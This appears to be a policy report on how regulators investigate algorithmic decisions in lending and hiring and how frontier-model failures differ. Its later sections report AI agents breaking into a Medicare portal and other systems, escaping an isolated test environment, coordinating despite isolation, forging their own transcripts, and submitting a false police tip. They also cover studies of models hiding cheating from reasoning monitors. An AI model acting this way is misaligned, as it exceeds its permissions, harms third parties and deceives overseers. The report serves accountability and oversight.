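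Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, whether or not the employer had switched on the tools. This comparison proves less than it seems to. Suppose people over 40 send 1,000 applications to employers with a ranking tool and 1,000 similar ones to employers without it, and the tool halves their chance of an interview.

| | Tool on | Tool off |
|---|---|---|
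| Applications | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Interviews | 40 | 80 |
| Rejection or silence | 960 | 920 |

If only unsuccessful applicants join a lawsuit, all of their statements will describe rejection or silence, whether or not the employer used the tool. Nobody can calculate the interview rates of 4% and 8% without the successful applications as well. This also hurts the plaintiffs, because they can't use their statements alone to show that the tool made a difference.

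Better evidence would compare how the tools treated older and younger applicants. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data that the company and others produced for the lawsuit do not include it. It also says the expert gave no opinion on causation. The 15,000 people who joined could supply their ages, but all were at least 40, so there would be no younger group to compare them with. An expert could estimate ages from graduation years, much as investigators estimate race from surnames and addresses, with the same risk of error. Another option would be to run the same CVs through the tools with only the graduation years changed, but this would require access to the right versions of the tools.

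Even a clear difference in scores would not show how employers used them. Workday argues that it only supplied the software and did not reject anyone. It adds that more than 11,500 organisations use the software, each with its own settings. The same score could be harmless at a company where recruiters read every application but decisive at one where they read only the highest-ranked ones. Workday argues that a court would therefore have to examine each job separately. The plaintiffs want the court to treat the AI system as a practice common to all applicants, because one applicant's case would rarely be worth the cost of that examination.

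Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members will have to pursue their age claims separately, and most will probably give up. Even if she keeps it together, they will still have to prove that Workday's tools disadvantaged older applicants.

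## What did the investigations change, and what did they miss?

The table compares nine of the cases. Most were official investigations, but a law firm monitored Upstart by agreement, and the Workday case is a private lawsuit.

| Case | Trigger | Time to outcome | Evidence obtained | What the firm explained, and to whom | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Card | Viral tweets | 16 months | Internal records, interviews, nearly 400,000 applications | Factors behind each disputed decision, to the regulator | No violation found; faster appeals |
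| Upstart | Campaign group's study | About 4 years | Access to the model, loan data | How the model worked, to the monitor | Approval gap for Black applicants; most recommendations adopted |
| Earnest | No known complaint | Unknown | Model variables, a database menu, staff messages | Staff sometimes had to guess the model's reasons | $2.5 million; new tests and records |
| Berlin bank | One customer's complaint | Unknown | Unpublished | General information about scoring, to the customer | €300,000 fine |
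| KSV1870 and energy supplier | One customer's complaint | Refusal in 2023, decision in 2025 | How the supplier used the score | No proper explanation to the customer | Scoring ruled unlawful; explanation ordered |
| GEICO | One customer's complaint | Unknown | Unpublished | Nothing public about how the tool selects people | More time and fewer documents for customers |
| UnitedHealthcare | Senate inquiry | Opened in 2023, report in 2024 | More than 280,000 pages from three insurers | Disputed the tool's role, to the Senate | Published denial rates; recommendations |
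| iTutorGroup | One applicant who applied twice | 15 months from lawsuit to settlement | Two applications with different birth dates | Denied wrongdoing | $365,000 for more than 200 people |
| Workday | One applicant's complaint | Pending since 2023 | Testimony, list of employers using the tools | Says employers make the decisions, to the court | No finding yet |

### Better notices, few findings about models

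Five of the nine cases led to a penalty, an order or a change related to how a firm explained its decisions or handled objections. Goldman let cardholders appeal sooner, Earnest promised to give accurate reasons for its decisions, and GEICO made its document checks easier to pass. The Berlin and Austrian authorities acted against firms that had not adequately explained their decisions to applicants. The Upstart reports were the only ones to publish test results for a model.

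It is much easier to prove that a firm explained a decision badly than to prove that its model is bad. An investigator can compare a notice with the record of the decision and see whether they match. Testing a model for unequal results takes far more data and judgement, and the firm can dispute every step, as Upstart did. A regulator with few statisticians will probably pursue the violation it can prove, and if the firm settles, the regulator may never have to publish its analysis of the model.

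When regulators objected to how a system made decisions, they mostly objected to rules or inputs that a person could read. Massachusetts banned Earnest from using the school default rate and its old immigration rule, both of which Earnest had already dropped by the time it settled. The EEOC sued iTutorGroup over a fixed age limit. Upstart is the main exception, because the monitor tested the approval results of a machine-learning model and proposed a different model.

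As a result, people are more likely to learn why a firm refused them, but the decisions may be no better. GEICO's agreement, for example, doesn't address how its tool selects customers.

The people who objected loudest sometimes got what they wanted before any investigation had finished. Goldman raised Jamie Heinemeier Hansson's credit limit within days, and KSV1870 improved the energy customer's score after he threatened to sue. People who had not complained usually got less. Earnest, for example, did not have to reconsider any past applications.

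### Who complains

Most of the people who complained to New York about the Apple Card were used to getting credit easily. Many could also notice a problem by comparing their limit with a spouse's, but a single woman whom Goldman had rejected had no such comparison to make.

Complaints can give a misleading picture of who is being harmed. Suppose a lender's faulty rule wrongly rejects 1,000 well-off applicants and 10,000 poorer ones. If 2% of the well-off applicants complain but only 0.1% of the poorer ones do, the regulator receives 20 complaints from well-off people and 10 from poorer people. The rule would seem to harm mainly the well-off, although more than nine in ten of its victims are poorer. A regulator that investigates only after 15 similar complaints would not investigate at all if the rule affected only the poorer group.

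The appeal figures for Medicare Advantage showed that most people don't object, even when they have a good chance of winning. Those figures don't show whether poorer people complain less. Some people with little money or influence do bring cases, including several lawsuits by tenants and prisoners that Chien and colleagues found. Nobody in these cases compared the complainants with everyone the decisions had harmed, so it is unknown how unrepresentative the complainants were.

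A less obvious bias comes from the firms. Those that hide their software or give false reasons may attract the fewest complaints.

### What publicity does

Publicity can start an investigation within days, as the Apple Card tweets did, but it doesn't guarantee a finding. No regulator appears to have announced a finding about HireVue or Lemonade, despite the criticism of both.

Firms often changed their practices without waiting for regulators, as Goldman did with appeals and HireVue with facial analysis. In these cases, publicity seems to have affected when inquiries began and how firms behaved more than what investigators found. The evidence is weak because well-publicised cases are the easiest to find, and nobody has compared them with similar complaints that stayed private.

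Publicity also influences what regulators look for. The tweets about the Apple Card alleged sex discrimination, so New York's regulator tested for that and did not detect the billing failures that the CFPB later penalised. The customers affected by those failures had also complained, but to the companies rather than in public.

### When one complaint is enough

Supporters of complaint-led enforcement can reply that complaints don't have to be representative. Software applies the same rule to everyone, so one person's case can expose a fault that affects thousands. One woman's two applications to iTutorGroup led to payments for more than 200 people. One driver's cancelled policy changed GEICO's checks for new customers in Pennsylvania, and a dispute over a €10 phone contract settled what firms across the EU must explain.

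Investigating a complaint works well when the fault is visible in a single case, such as an age limit, a false reason or a missing explanation, but badly when a ranking tool only lowers an applicant's odds. In the earlier example of a tool that halved older applicants' chance of an interview, their chance of rejection rose only from 92% to 96%, so one rejection would reveal almost nothing about the tool. An investigator would need the results of many applicants, and a legal reason to ask for them.

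### The US retreat from disparate impact

In the United States, that legal reason has weakened since 2025. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that aims to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*. He told federal agencies to give such cases low priority and asked the attorney general whether federal law overrides state laws on the subject.

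The government's main argument is about equal treatment. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) argues that a firm facing liability for unequal results will adjust its decisions by race to even them out, and that this is itself discrimination. It also argues that the threat of liability keeps employers from hiring on merit. The order required agencies to review their pending investigations, lawsuits and court-approved settlements. *Trump's Executive Order*, a critical analysis by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, says the order also pushed agencies to ask courts to lift settlements and injunctions the agencies had already won.

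In 1991 Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, and a president can't repeal a law by executive order. Workers can still sue on that basis, but the president has a great deal of influence over which cases federal agencies pursue.

#### Employment

In September 2025 the EEOC told staff to close every charge based solely on disparate impact by the end of the month, with limited exceptions. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025) reports that workers would get letters by 31 October allowing them to sue, and would then have 90 days to do so. If a charge alleged both disparate impact and disparate treatment, staff could continue only with the disparate treatment part.

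These workers lost a free public investigation. In the Associated Press' *Civil Rights Agency Drops a Key Tool Used to Investigate Workplace Discrimination* (2025), Christine Webber, a lawyer who represents workers, said that such investigations can be difficult and costly, and that disparate impact is particularly important for policing AI. The hiring cases support her view. The EEOC could still bring the iTutorGroup case, because a fixed age limit is disparate treatment. But it would now close a charge like Derek Mobley's if the charge rested only on the unequal results of Workday's software.

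Leah Cross, a former Amazon delivery driver, challenged the new policy in court. She had filed a charge in May 2023 alleging that Amazon denied its drivers bathroom breaks and that this harmed women more than men. Her lawyers at Public Justice argued that Congress requires the EEOC to investigate every charge within its jurisdiction, and that the agency had in effect made a new rule in secret. HR Dive reports that a federal judge dismissed the case in November 2025 because Cross lacked standing, meaning a personal stake sufficient for the court to hear the case. The judge therefore did not decide whether the policy is lawful.

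The EEOC has also moved to withdraw the guidelines on how employers can justify a hiring test with unequal results. The four-fifths threshold comes from these guidelines. According to the law firm Ogletree, the government projected in its agenda that final action would come in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027. The Justice Department had argued in June that the guidelines "embrace an unconstitutional reading of Title VII", as quoted by FindLaw.

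The department also wants investigators and courts to presume that an employer's selection procedures are related to the job. This would be a serious obstacle for an applicant like Grace, who would have to rebut the presumption about a program she has never seen. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* summarises a reply by former agency leaders, who point out that the Supreme Court has enforced Title VII's bans on both kinds of discrimination for many years, and that the department relies heavily on an opinion that only one justice signed.

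Investigators may have less data too. The EEOC voted to propose that employers no longer report the demographics of their workforces, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*. Investigators can use such reports to find employers with unusual workforces and decide which to look at, although the reports don't show who applied for a job or what a ranking tool did.

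#### Credit

The CFPB's new credit rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), has been in force since 21 July 2026. The agency bases its case mainly on the wording of the Act, which forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims under laws that refer to the consequences of an action, with phrases such as "otherwise adversely affect". The CFPB found no such phrase in the Act. It objects that the Federal Reserve, which wrote the original regulation in the 1970s, relied only on congressional committee reports.

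Critics reply that the Fair Housing Act's section on home loans has no such phrase either, yet the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under it in 2015. The CFPB answers that the Court barely explained this part of its ruling and relied on an older case about a law that did mention effects. Critics also point out that courts setting punitive damages under the credit law must consider whether a violation was intentional, which implies that some violations are unintentional. Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the law to intentional discrimination.

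Both sides have a reasonable legal case. One federal appeals court has held that the credit law allows disparate impact claims, and two others have assumed it does without deciding. But Consumer Finance Monitor predicts that the question will reach the Supreme Court, where the conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB.

The CFPB also worries that lenders will take race into account to avoid liability, or will hold back new products because they can't predict the effect on each group. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed the change. Some critics noted that the agency had given no example of a lender adjusting its policies by race. They also argued that credit differs from college admissions because approving one applicant's loan need not mean denying another's.

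Upstart's results partly support each side. The monitor used estimates of applicants' race to choose between models, which is roughly what the CFPB fears, though neither model used race to decide on an application. The monitor's preferred alternative improved approval ratios for Black and Hispanic applicants and increased the number of people who took out a loan. It therefore did more than move a fixed number of loans between groups, though it might still have left some people whom the existing model approved worse off.

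Under the new rule, a neutral factor is still illegal if a lender designs or applies it as a proxy to disadvantage a group. Investigators therefore need evidence of what a lender's staff intended, and staff messages may matter more than approval rates. Such evidence would be hard to find in a case like Earnest's. Earnest's employees chose the school default rate because they expected it to predict default, and the federal rule permits that motive whatever the effect on Black applicants. Statistics can still help show disparate treatment, for example if employees apply a policy inconsistently.

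NCLC confirms that the duties to send accurate refusal notices and keep records have not changed, so federal regulators can still act on the kind of violation they were already best at proving. But they may look for violations less often. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* notes that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has deferred its upcoming fair lending examinations.

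The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) began the first lawsuit against the credit rule. Relman Colfax, Upstart's former monitor, is among the firms representing the plaintiffs. According to Rouzer, lawyers from the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the National Consumer Law Center represent the plaintiffs in the second lawsuit, filed in October. The Center's guides to the rule are useful, but they come from one side of the dispute.

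#### What state law still allows

People can still bring disparate impact claims over mortgages under the federal Fair Housing Act, even though the housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own regulation on the subject. For car loans, credit cards and personal loans, they generally have to rely on state law. The National Consumer Law Center lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. New York's financial regulator has written to remind lenders that the state's ban on discrimination can cover unequal results.

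New Jersey has set out how such claims work in more detail than any other state. Its December 2025 rule covers jobs, housing and home loans, and state officials have said that its provisions on automated decisions apply to lending. The Mortgage Bankers Association, which represents lenders, sued in September 2026 to block the rule. The association objects that someone can challenge a lender using national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and need not show that the gap between groups is large (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

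The association has a fair point about census figures. A lender's applicants can differ greatly from the local population, so a gap measured against census figures may have nothing to do with the lender's model. But people outside the lender usually can't get better data. A regulator could use the census figures to decide whom to investigate and then demand the applicants' records.

According to the lawsuit, New Jersey also requires a home lender to prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists. In a dispute like Upstart's, the company would have to show why the fairer model was unsuitable. The association argues that lenders could safely comply only by considering race, which federal law forbids. It also argues that federal law overrides the state rule. No judge had ruled on this when the association sued. If it wins on the second argument, similar rules in other states could also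 be at risk.

For now, many lenders have reasons to keep testing their models. One commenter on the CFPB's proposal predicted that banks would hardly change their compliance programmes, because states and private plaintiffs could still bring claims. Some industry groups asked the agency to confirm that lenders may keep estimating applicants' race for these tests. Lenders operating only in states with weaker laws have less reason to test, and state investigators can't easily help people who live elsewhere.

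### How regulators should look for problems

Several industry groups that supported the CFPB's rule think the ban on disparate treatment protects consumers well enough. Some complained that examiners had measured disparate impact inconsistently, leaving lenders unsure what to fix. This is an argument for enforcing clear existing rules when someone reports a violation. That approach spares firms with no sign of trouble, and it would have been enough in the iTutorGroup and GEICO cases.

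It did badly in New York City, where the consumer department relied mainly on complaints about hiring software and received almost none.

Routine examination can find problems that applicants don't notice, because an examiner can choose files at random. Suppose 5% of a lender's refusal notices give a false reason. A random sample of 60 notices would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Measuring a gap between groups takes far more cases, but an examiner can ask for the lender's whole database. The inspector general's review of Medicare Advantage denials worked in a similar way, so it did not depend on patients appealing.

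Examinations have serious weaknesses too. The public rarely sees the findings, and examiners can miss problems outside the subject they came to check. Examinations also depend on the government in office, as the deferred bank examinations show. In hiring, no regulator could visit every organisation that uses Workday's software. A regulator could examine Workday itself much more easily, but would still need records from a sample of employers to learn how they used the software's results.

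Lawmakers can instead make firms pay for their own audits. New York City tried this, but few employers published audits, probably in part because they could decide whether the law applied to them. Earnest's annual tests are more promising because the state knows that the company must run them, and the state can check the results. Audits also need to have consequences. An employer that publishes a poor ratio may still face a private lawsuit or a state investigation, but the EEOC no longer pursues cases based only on such results.

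Stronger rights to an explanation would help individuals most. If US lenders had to explain low credit limits as well as refusals, Jamie could have learned which factor had reduced hers without waiting for a regulator. In Austria, CK's right to an explanation produced an answer that contradicted the refusal, a contradiction that a general audit would probably have missed. But Earnest's applicants already had a right to accurate reasons, and some allegedly got false ones. Even accurate explanations of individual refusals don't reveal unequal results between groups.

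The cases suggest that regulators should look for unequal results mainly through routine examinations, and use complaints to decide where to look first. When a complaint exposes a false reason for a refusal, for example, the regulator could randomly sample refusals from the same model to find out how many other people were given false reasons. State banking and insurance departments can already do this, since they can demand files without a complaint. The EEOC, which relies almost entirely on people coming forward, would have to work very differently.

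## How do investigations of frontier-model failures differ?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok all run on frontier models. People talk to them and also use them as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by searching websites, running programs or filling in forms. A failure can be giving a teenager a dangerous answer, or breaking into a government website while researching something harmless.

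If a bank used a frontier model to reject loan applications, it would still have to send accurate adverse action notices. But most of the frontier-model failures that regulators are now investigating do not involve lending or hiring, and the evidence about them is different.

### Comparing a refused loan with a failed agent

Suppose Farah, who runs an online shop, asks an AI agent to delete old orders. Over 60 steps, the agent reads her files, writes a short program and deletes the records of 3,000 current customers. Her case differs in several ways from that of Nadia, whose lender refused her a car loan.

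| | Nadia's refusal | Farah's deleted records |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A fixed set of facts, such as income and missed payments | Farah's request, the seller's standing instructions to the agent, and every file the agent read |
| Running it again | The same model version and inputs should give the same score | The agent may act differently each time |
| Reasons the law requires | The specific main reasons | Generally none |
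| Who is responsible | The lender | Possibly the developer, the company selling the agent, and Farah |
| Similar cases | Thousands of other applicants | Possibly none |

An investigator could test Nadia's refusal by changing her income and rerunning the model. In Farah's case, the input that mattered might be a confusing file name that the agent read at step 12. If the investigator renames the file, the agent may write a different program, and then every later step will differ.

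Even an unchanged rerun may not reproduce the failure. If each of the 60 steps independently has a 98% chance of coming out the same way again, the chance that they all do is about 30%. Some failures are also very rare. If the agent makes this mistake once in 10,000 attempts, an investigator who repeats the task 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. A company whose customers run the agent a million times would still face about 100 such failures.

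Because developers don't have to give reasons for what an agent did, investigators can't rely on the violation they found easiest to prove in lending, a false notice. If the developer tells Farah that the agent "misunderstood the request", no rule sets how specific that explanation must be. Investigators would usually have to show instead that a company broke a promise or failed to take reasonable precautions.

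Regulators may also not know which company to investigate. The developer trained the model, but the seller let the agent delete files without asking, and Farah's request may have been vague. Workday and the employers that use its software similarly disagree about who is responsible.

Farah has one advantage over Nadia, because the agent's log may list every command it ran. She can find out what the agent did, and mainly lacks an explanation of why.

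### What regulators have demanded from developers

The FTC began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On 14 October it sent each company a civil investigative demand, the kind of subpoena the CFPB could have sent Nadia's lender. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand is more than 50 pages long and that the FTC is seeking documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies.

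Twelve days later the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency said people at other AI companies had received such demands too, as Curi reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Neither company appears to have published its answers. Anthropic has told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. It also expects to remain under disproportionate government scrutiny.

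The request for marketing materials suggests one way the FTC could build a case, since the agency can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company advertised its agents as safe while its own records showed serious incidents, the FTC could argue that the company had misled customers, without establishing why any agent misbehaved. The patients suing Cigna similarly base their case on a broken promise.

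This argument would be less useful when an agent harms someone who never saw the advertising, such as the owner of a website it breaks into. The FTC could argue that running the agent without proper safeguards was unfair, but it would have to show substantial injury to consumers. That may be difficult if the agent did little damage.

Most of these incidents came to light through developers' disclosures rather than public complaints. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and found three cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems. It described them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. The FTC could therefore investigate largely because the developers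 had looked for failures and published them.

#### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, and Florida had sued in June. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". OpenAI also says it wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

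In these cases the user, or a grieving family, may have the whole conversation. The conversation can show that ChatGPT gave a teenager dangerous advice, but not how often this happens or whether the advice caused what the teenager did next. To estimate how often it happens, investigators would need a sample of other conversations, most of them private and many about painful subjects. They could more easily ask for OpenAI's safety tests and compare the results with what the company told parents. Those tests would also help show what the company knew before anyone was hurt.

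#### The inquiries into Grok

The British and EU investigations of Grok began with a public outcry. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok to alter photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or undressed. Grok posted many of the images publicly.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users. X replied in time, and on 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation. The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. On 26 January the Commission opened formal proceedings to establish whether X had assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok's features to its service in the EU. In February the British and Irish data protection authorities began their own inquiries into how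 the companies had used people's personal data.

X changed Grok while these inquiries were starting, much as Goldman changed its appeals after the Apple Card tweets. X first limited image generation on its platform to paying users. On 14 January it announced measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

Regulators can judge much of this case without knowing why Grok produced any particular image. The user's request and the image are visible, and the harm is obvious. Regulators need to know what X expected to happen, which safeguards it tested and how quickly it responded. Most of that information should be in emails, risk assessments and records of changes to the system.

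Deciding who is responsible is harder. A user asked for each image, xAI had developed the model, and X published the result. Ofcom said in February that it could not investigate illegal images made with the separate Grok service, because of how Britain's Online Safety Act covers chatbots. It could investigate images shared on X, so its powers depended partly on where someone had used the same model.

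### Two incidents that developers disclosed late

Two incidents from the summer of 2026 show how much outsiders depend on developers to tell them about a failure.

| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia police website |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 19 June | 18 July |
| Developer found it | By 12 August | About two months later |
| Developer told the authority | 10 September, after 83 days | 7 October, after 81 days |
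| Known effect | An agent read non-public files | The website marked a false tip as spam |

#### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament.

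OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia 29 days later, through an inbox meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. In the email, OpenAI described a "security vulnerability" that let the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, list files, and create a small test file. It said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or passwords.

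Staff at Services Australia saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. The government's procedures therefore caused some of the delay, though much less than OpenAI did.

Services Australia could have begun fixing the vulnerability while OpenAI continued its review. OpenAI might argue that it needed time to check what had happened before alarming anyone, but that would be a reasonable defence for only part of the 29 days. The company later apologised and admitted in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it "should have handled our response better". Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October, as Pearlman reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

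Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable", though he considered its direct effects minor. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government accepted all 18 recommendations from its agencies' review but did not release the full report, apparently for national security reasons. The public therefore can't tell how much the reviewers learned about why the agent broke in.

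Albanese did not directly answer when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. Hacking is usually a crime only if the person intends to gain access without permission, and OpenAI's staff had only asked for research on medical spending. The review suggested a new offence for a developer that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm. Prosecutors could then examine the company's precautions without having to decide what the agent intended.

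#### The false police tip

Anthropic instructed Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the form on that page, saying it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

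Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several kinds of incident but did not name the organisations involved, because they had asked not to be named and Anthropic wanted to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Philadelphia's police department chose to identify its own website. It objected that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families", and said that companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to the police.

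Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. This describes a pattern but doesn't explain its cause. It also seems to fit the Philadelphia case poorly, because the published account mentions no restriction that Claude worked around. An agent told to perform tasks on random pages was likely to reach a form it should not submit, so the design of the exercise may explain more than persistence does.

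Neither authority appears to have noticed anything wrong before the developer contacted it. A regulator waiting for complaints would not have received one. Once alerted, though, both could check part of the developer's account themselves. The police found the tip in their website's records, and Services Australia tested its portal. By contrast, Nadia and her lender's regulator had no independent record of how the model reached its decision.

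### How reliable are developers' explanations?

In October 2026, OpenAI admitted that it had no satisfying explanation for one agent's conduct. Developers can look for an explanation by checking their logs, rerunning the task, reading what the model wrote while working, or examining its internal calculations.

#### Logs

The best evidence of what happened is usually a complete log of the instructions an agent received, the commands it ran and the results. Such a log allowed OpenAI to describe the Medicare break-in weeks later. A log is less helpful for proving that something did not happen. When OpenAI found "no evidence" that its agent had accessed personal information, the reliability of that finding depended on whether the log was complete and how carefully the company had searched it.

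Finding the relevant records is a serious problem at this scale. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of a model's work on a task. The company had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, but the agent missed a set in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while preparing transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It then found a fourth incident in the set the agent had missed.

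Anthropic next searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this first stage flagged. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is much better evidence than the earlier search provided. But the first stage would have missed any failure that left no sign of internet access, and Claude could have missed something in the transcripts it reviewed. A month later, Anthropic reported further incidents, which it considered much less severe.

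A developer's logs partly solve the problem of finding comparable cases. An event that looks unique from outside may have hundreds of near matches in the logs, and investigators could use them to find out what the cases have in common.

#### Reruns

Replaying a decision is harder with a frontier model than with a credit score, even if the developer has kept the right version. Companies often let a model choose its words partly at random, so its answers vary, and they can still vary when this randomness is turned off. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gave one model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with the randomness off and got 80 different answers.

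The differences came mainly from how many requests the server was processing together. That number affected the order of the calculations, and therefore how the computer rounded the results. A tiny rounding difference could change one word, which could then change the rest of the answer. After the researchers changed the software, all 1,000 answers were identical. Exact replay is therefore possible in principle, but a developer has to prepare for it before the failure.

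An agent's behavior also depends on its surroundings. Investigators can't let an agent break into the Medicare portal again, so they need a copy of the portal as it was in June. The agent may behave differently if the copy is incomplete or looks like a test.

Reruns are more useful for measuring how often something happens. Suppose investigators repeat the Philadelphia exercise 200 times on a copy of the website, and Claude submits the form in 30 runs. They then add the instruction "do not submit forms" and repeat it another 200 times, and Claude submits the form in only two. This would be good evidence that a clearer instruction prevents most false tips, even though it wouldn't fully explain what happened on 18 July. It might be enough for a regulator deciding whether the developer took reasonable precautions.

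#### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can look like a ready-made explanation. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton et al., 2025) tested whether it is complete. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when it saw the hint, the hint had probably influenced it, so its written reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

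*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (METR, 2025) is more optimistic. It points out that models could use simple hints like these without writing anything down. When METR made the hints so complicated that the models had to work through them in writing, the text nearly always showed that they had used the hints.

Both results can be right. A plan to break into a website takes several difficult steps, so signs of it will probably appear in the model's reasoning, while a subtler influence, such as a user's apparent age or the tone of a question, may not appear there. For an investigator, the reasoning is therefore better evidence of what a model planned than of everything that affected it. Newer models may differ from the ones in these experiments.

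Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped writing about it. An investigator should therefore ask whether the developer trained the model similarly before trusting reasoning that shows no sign of misbehaviour.

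#### Looking inside the model

Asking a model afterwards why it did something is even less reliable. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by estimating the total and separately working out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, it instead described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one.

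The researchers saw the mismatch by using interpretability tools, which trace how parts of a model affect one another and its answer. They could also test an explanation by changing one of those parts and checking whether the answer changed as expected. These methods are closer to examining Upstart's model than to reading a reason code, because they don't rely on the explanation the model generates.

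But the tools gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then explained only part of what the model did. Most of the prompts were also short. An agent may read thousands of pages before it does something wrong, so tracing the cause of a real incident would be much harder. Tools have developed since 2025, but an investigator should still ask a developer how often its method works and whether it tested the explanation on the actual incident.

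#### Who can check the explanation

The developer controls nearly all this evidence, apart from the records of organisations such as the Philadelphia police. The developer also has an interest in choosing the explanation that makes the failure look easiest to fix. A regulator can reduce this problem by demanding the original logs and the settings needed for a rerun, and by letting independent experts test the explanation. The FTC's demands for documents on security incidents may cover some of this material, but only an outline of those demands is public.

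## What should developers record and report when a frontier model fails?

A regulator can demand a developer's records only if the developer kept them. The lending, insurance and hiring cases suggest seven practices that would make a frontier-model failure easier to investigate. The evidence is much better for some than for others.

### What to keep and what to do with complaints

Developers should keep the inputs, outputs and model version for every action that changes something outside the conversation, such as deleting a file, making a payment or submitting a form. Massachusetts required similar records from Earnest for each loan application. An agent's inputs also include its standing instructions, its permissions, and every file and web page it read. The case for keeping these records is strong because it doesn't depend on how the model works. Without a log, OpenAI could not have described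 the Medicare break-in weeks later.

An agent may also be able to falsify its own log, which a lender's scorecard could not do. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to exchange messages during a cybersecurity test, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that some had learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran. About 7% of the transcripts METR studied contained such false entries. The ones METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it could not rule out better forgeries. Developers should therefore store logs where agents cannot change them.

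Developers should also keep old versions of a model that investigators can run. The case for this is good but weaker, because rerunning a frontier model mostly shows how often a failure happens. About 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face used an unreleased research model, which OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted. METR could read what the model had written during the attack but could not query it.

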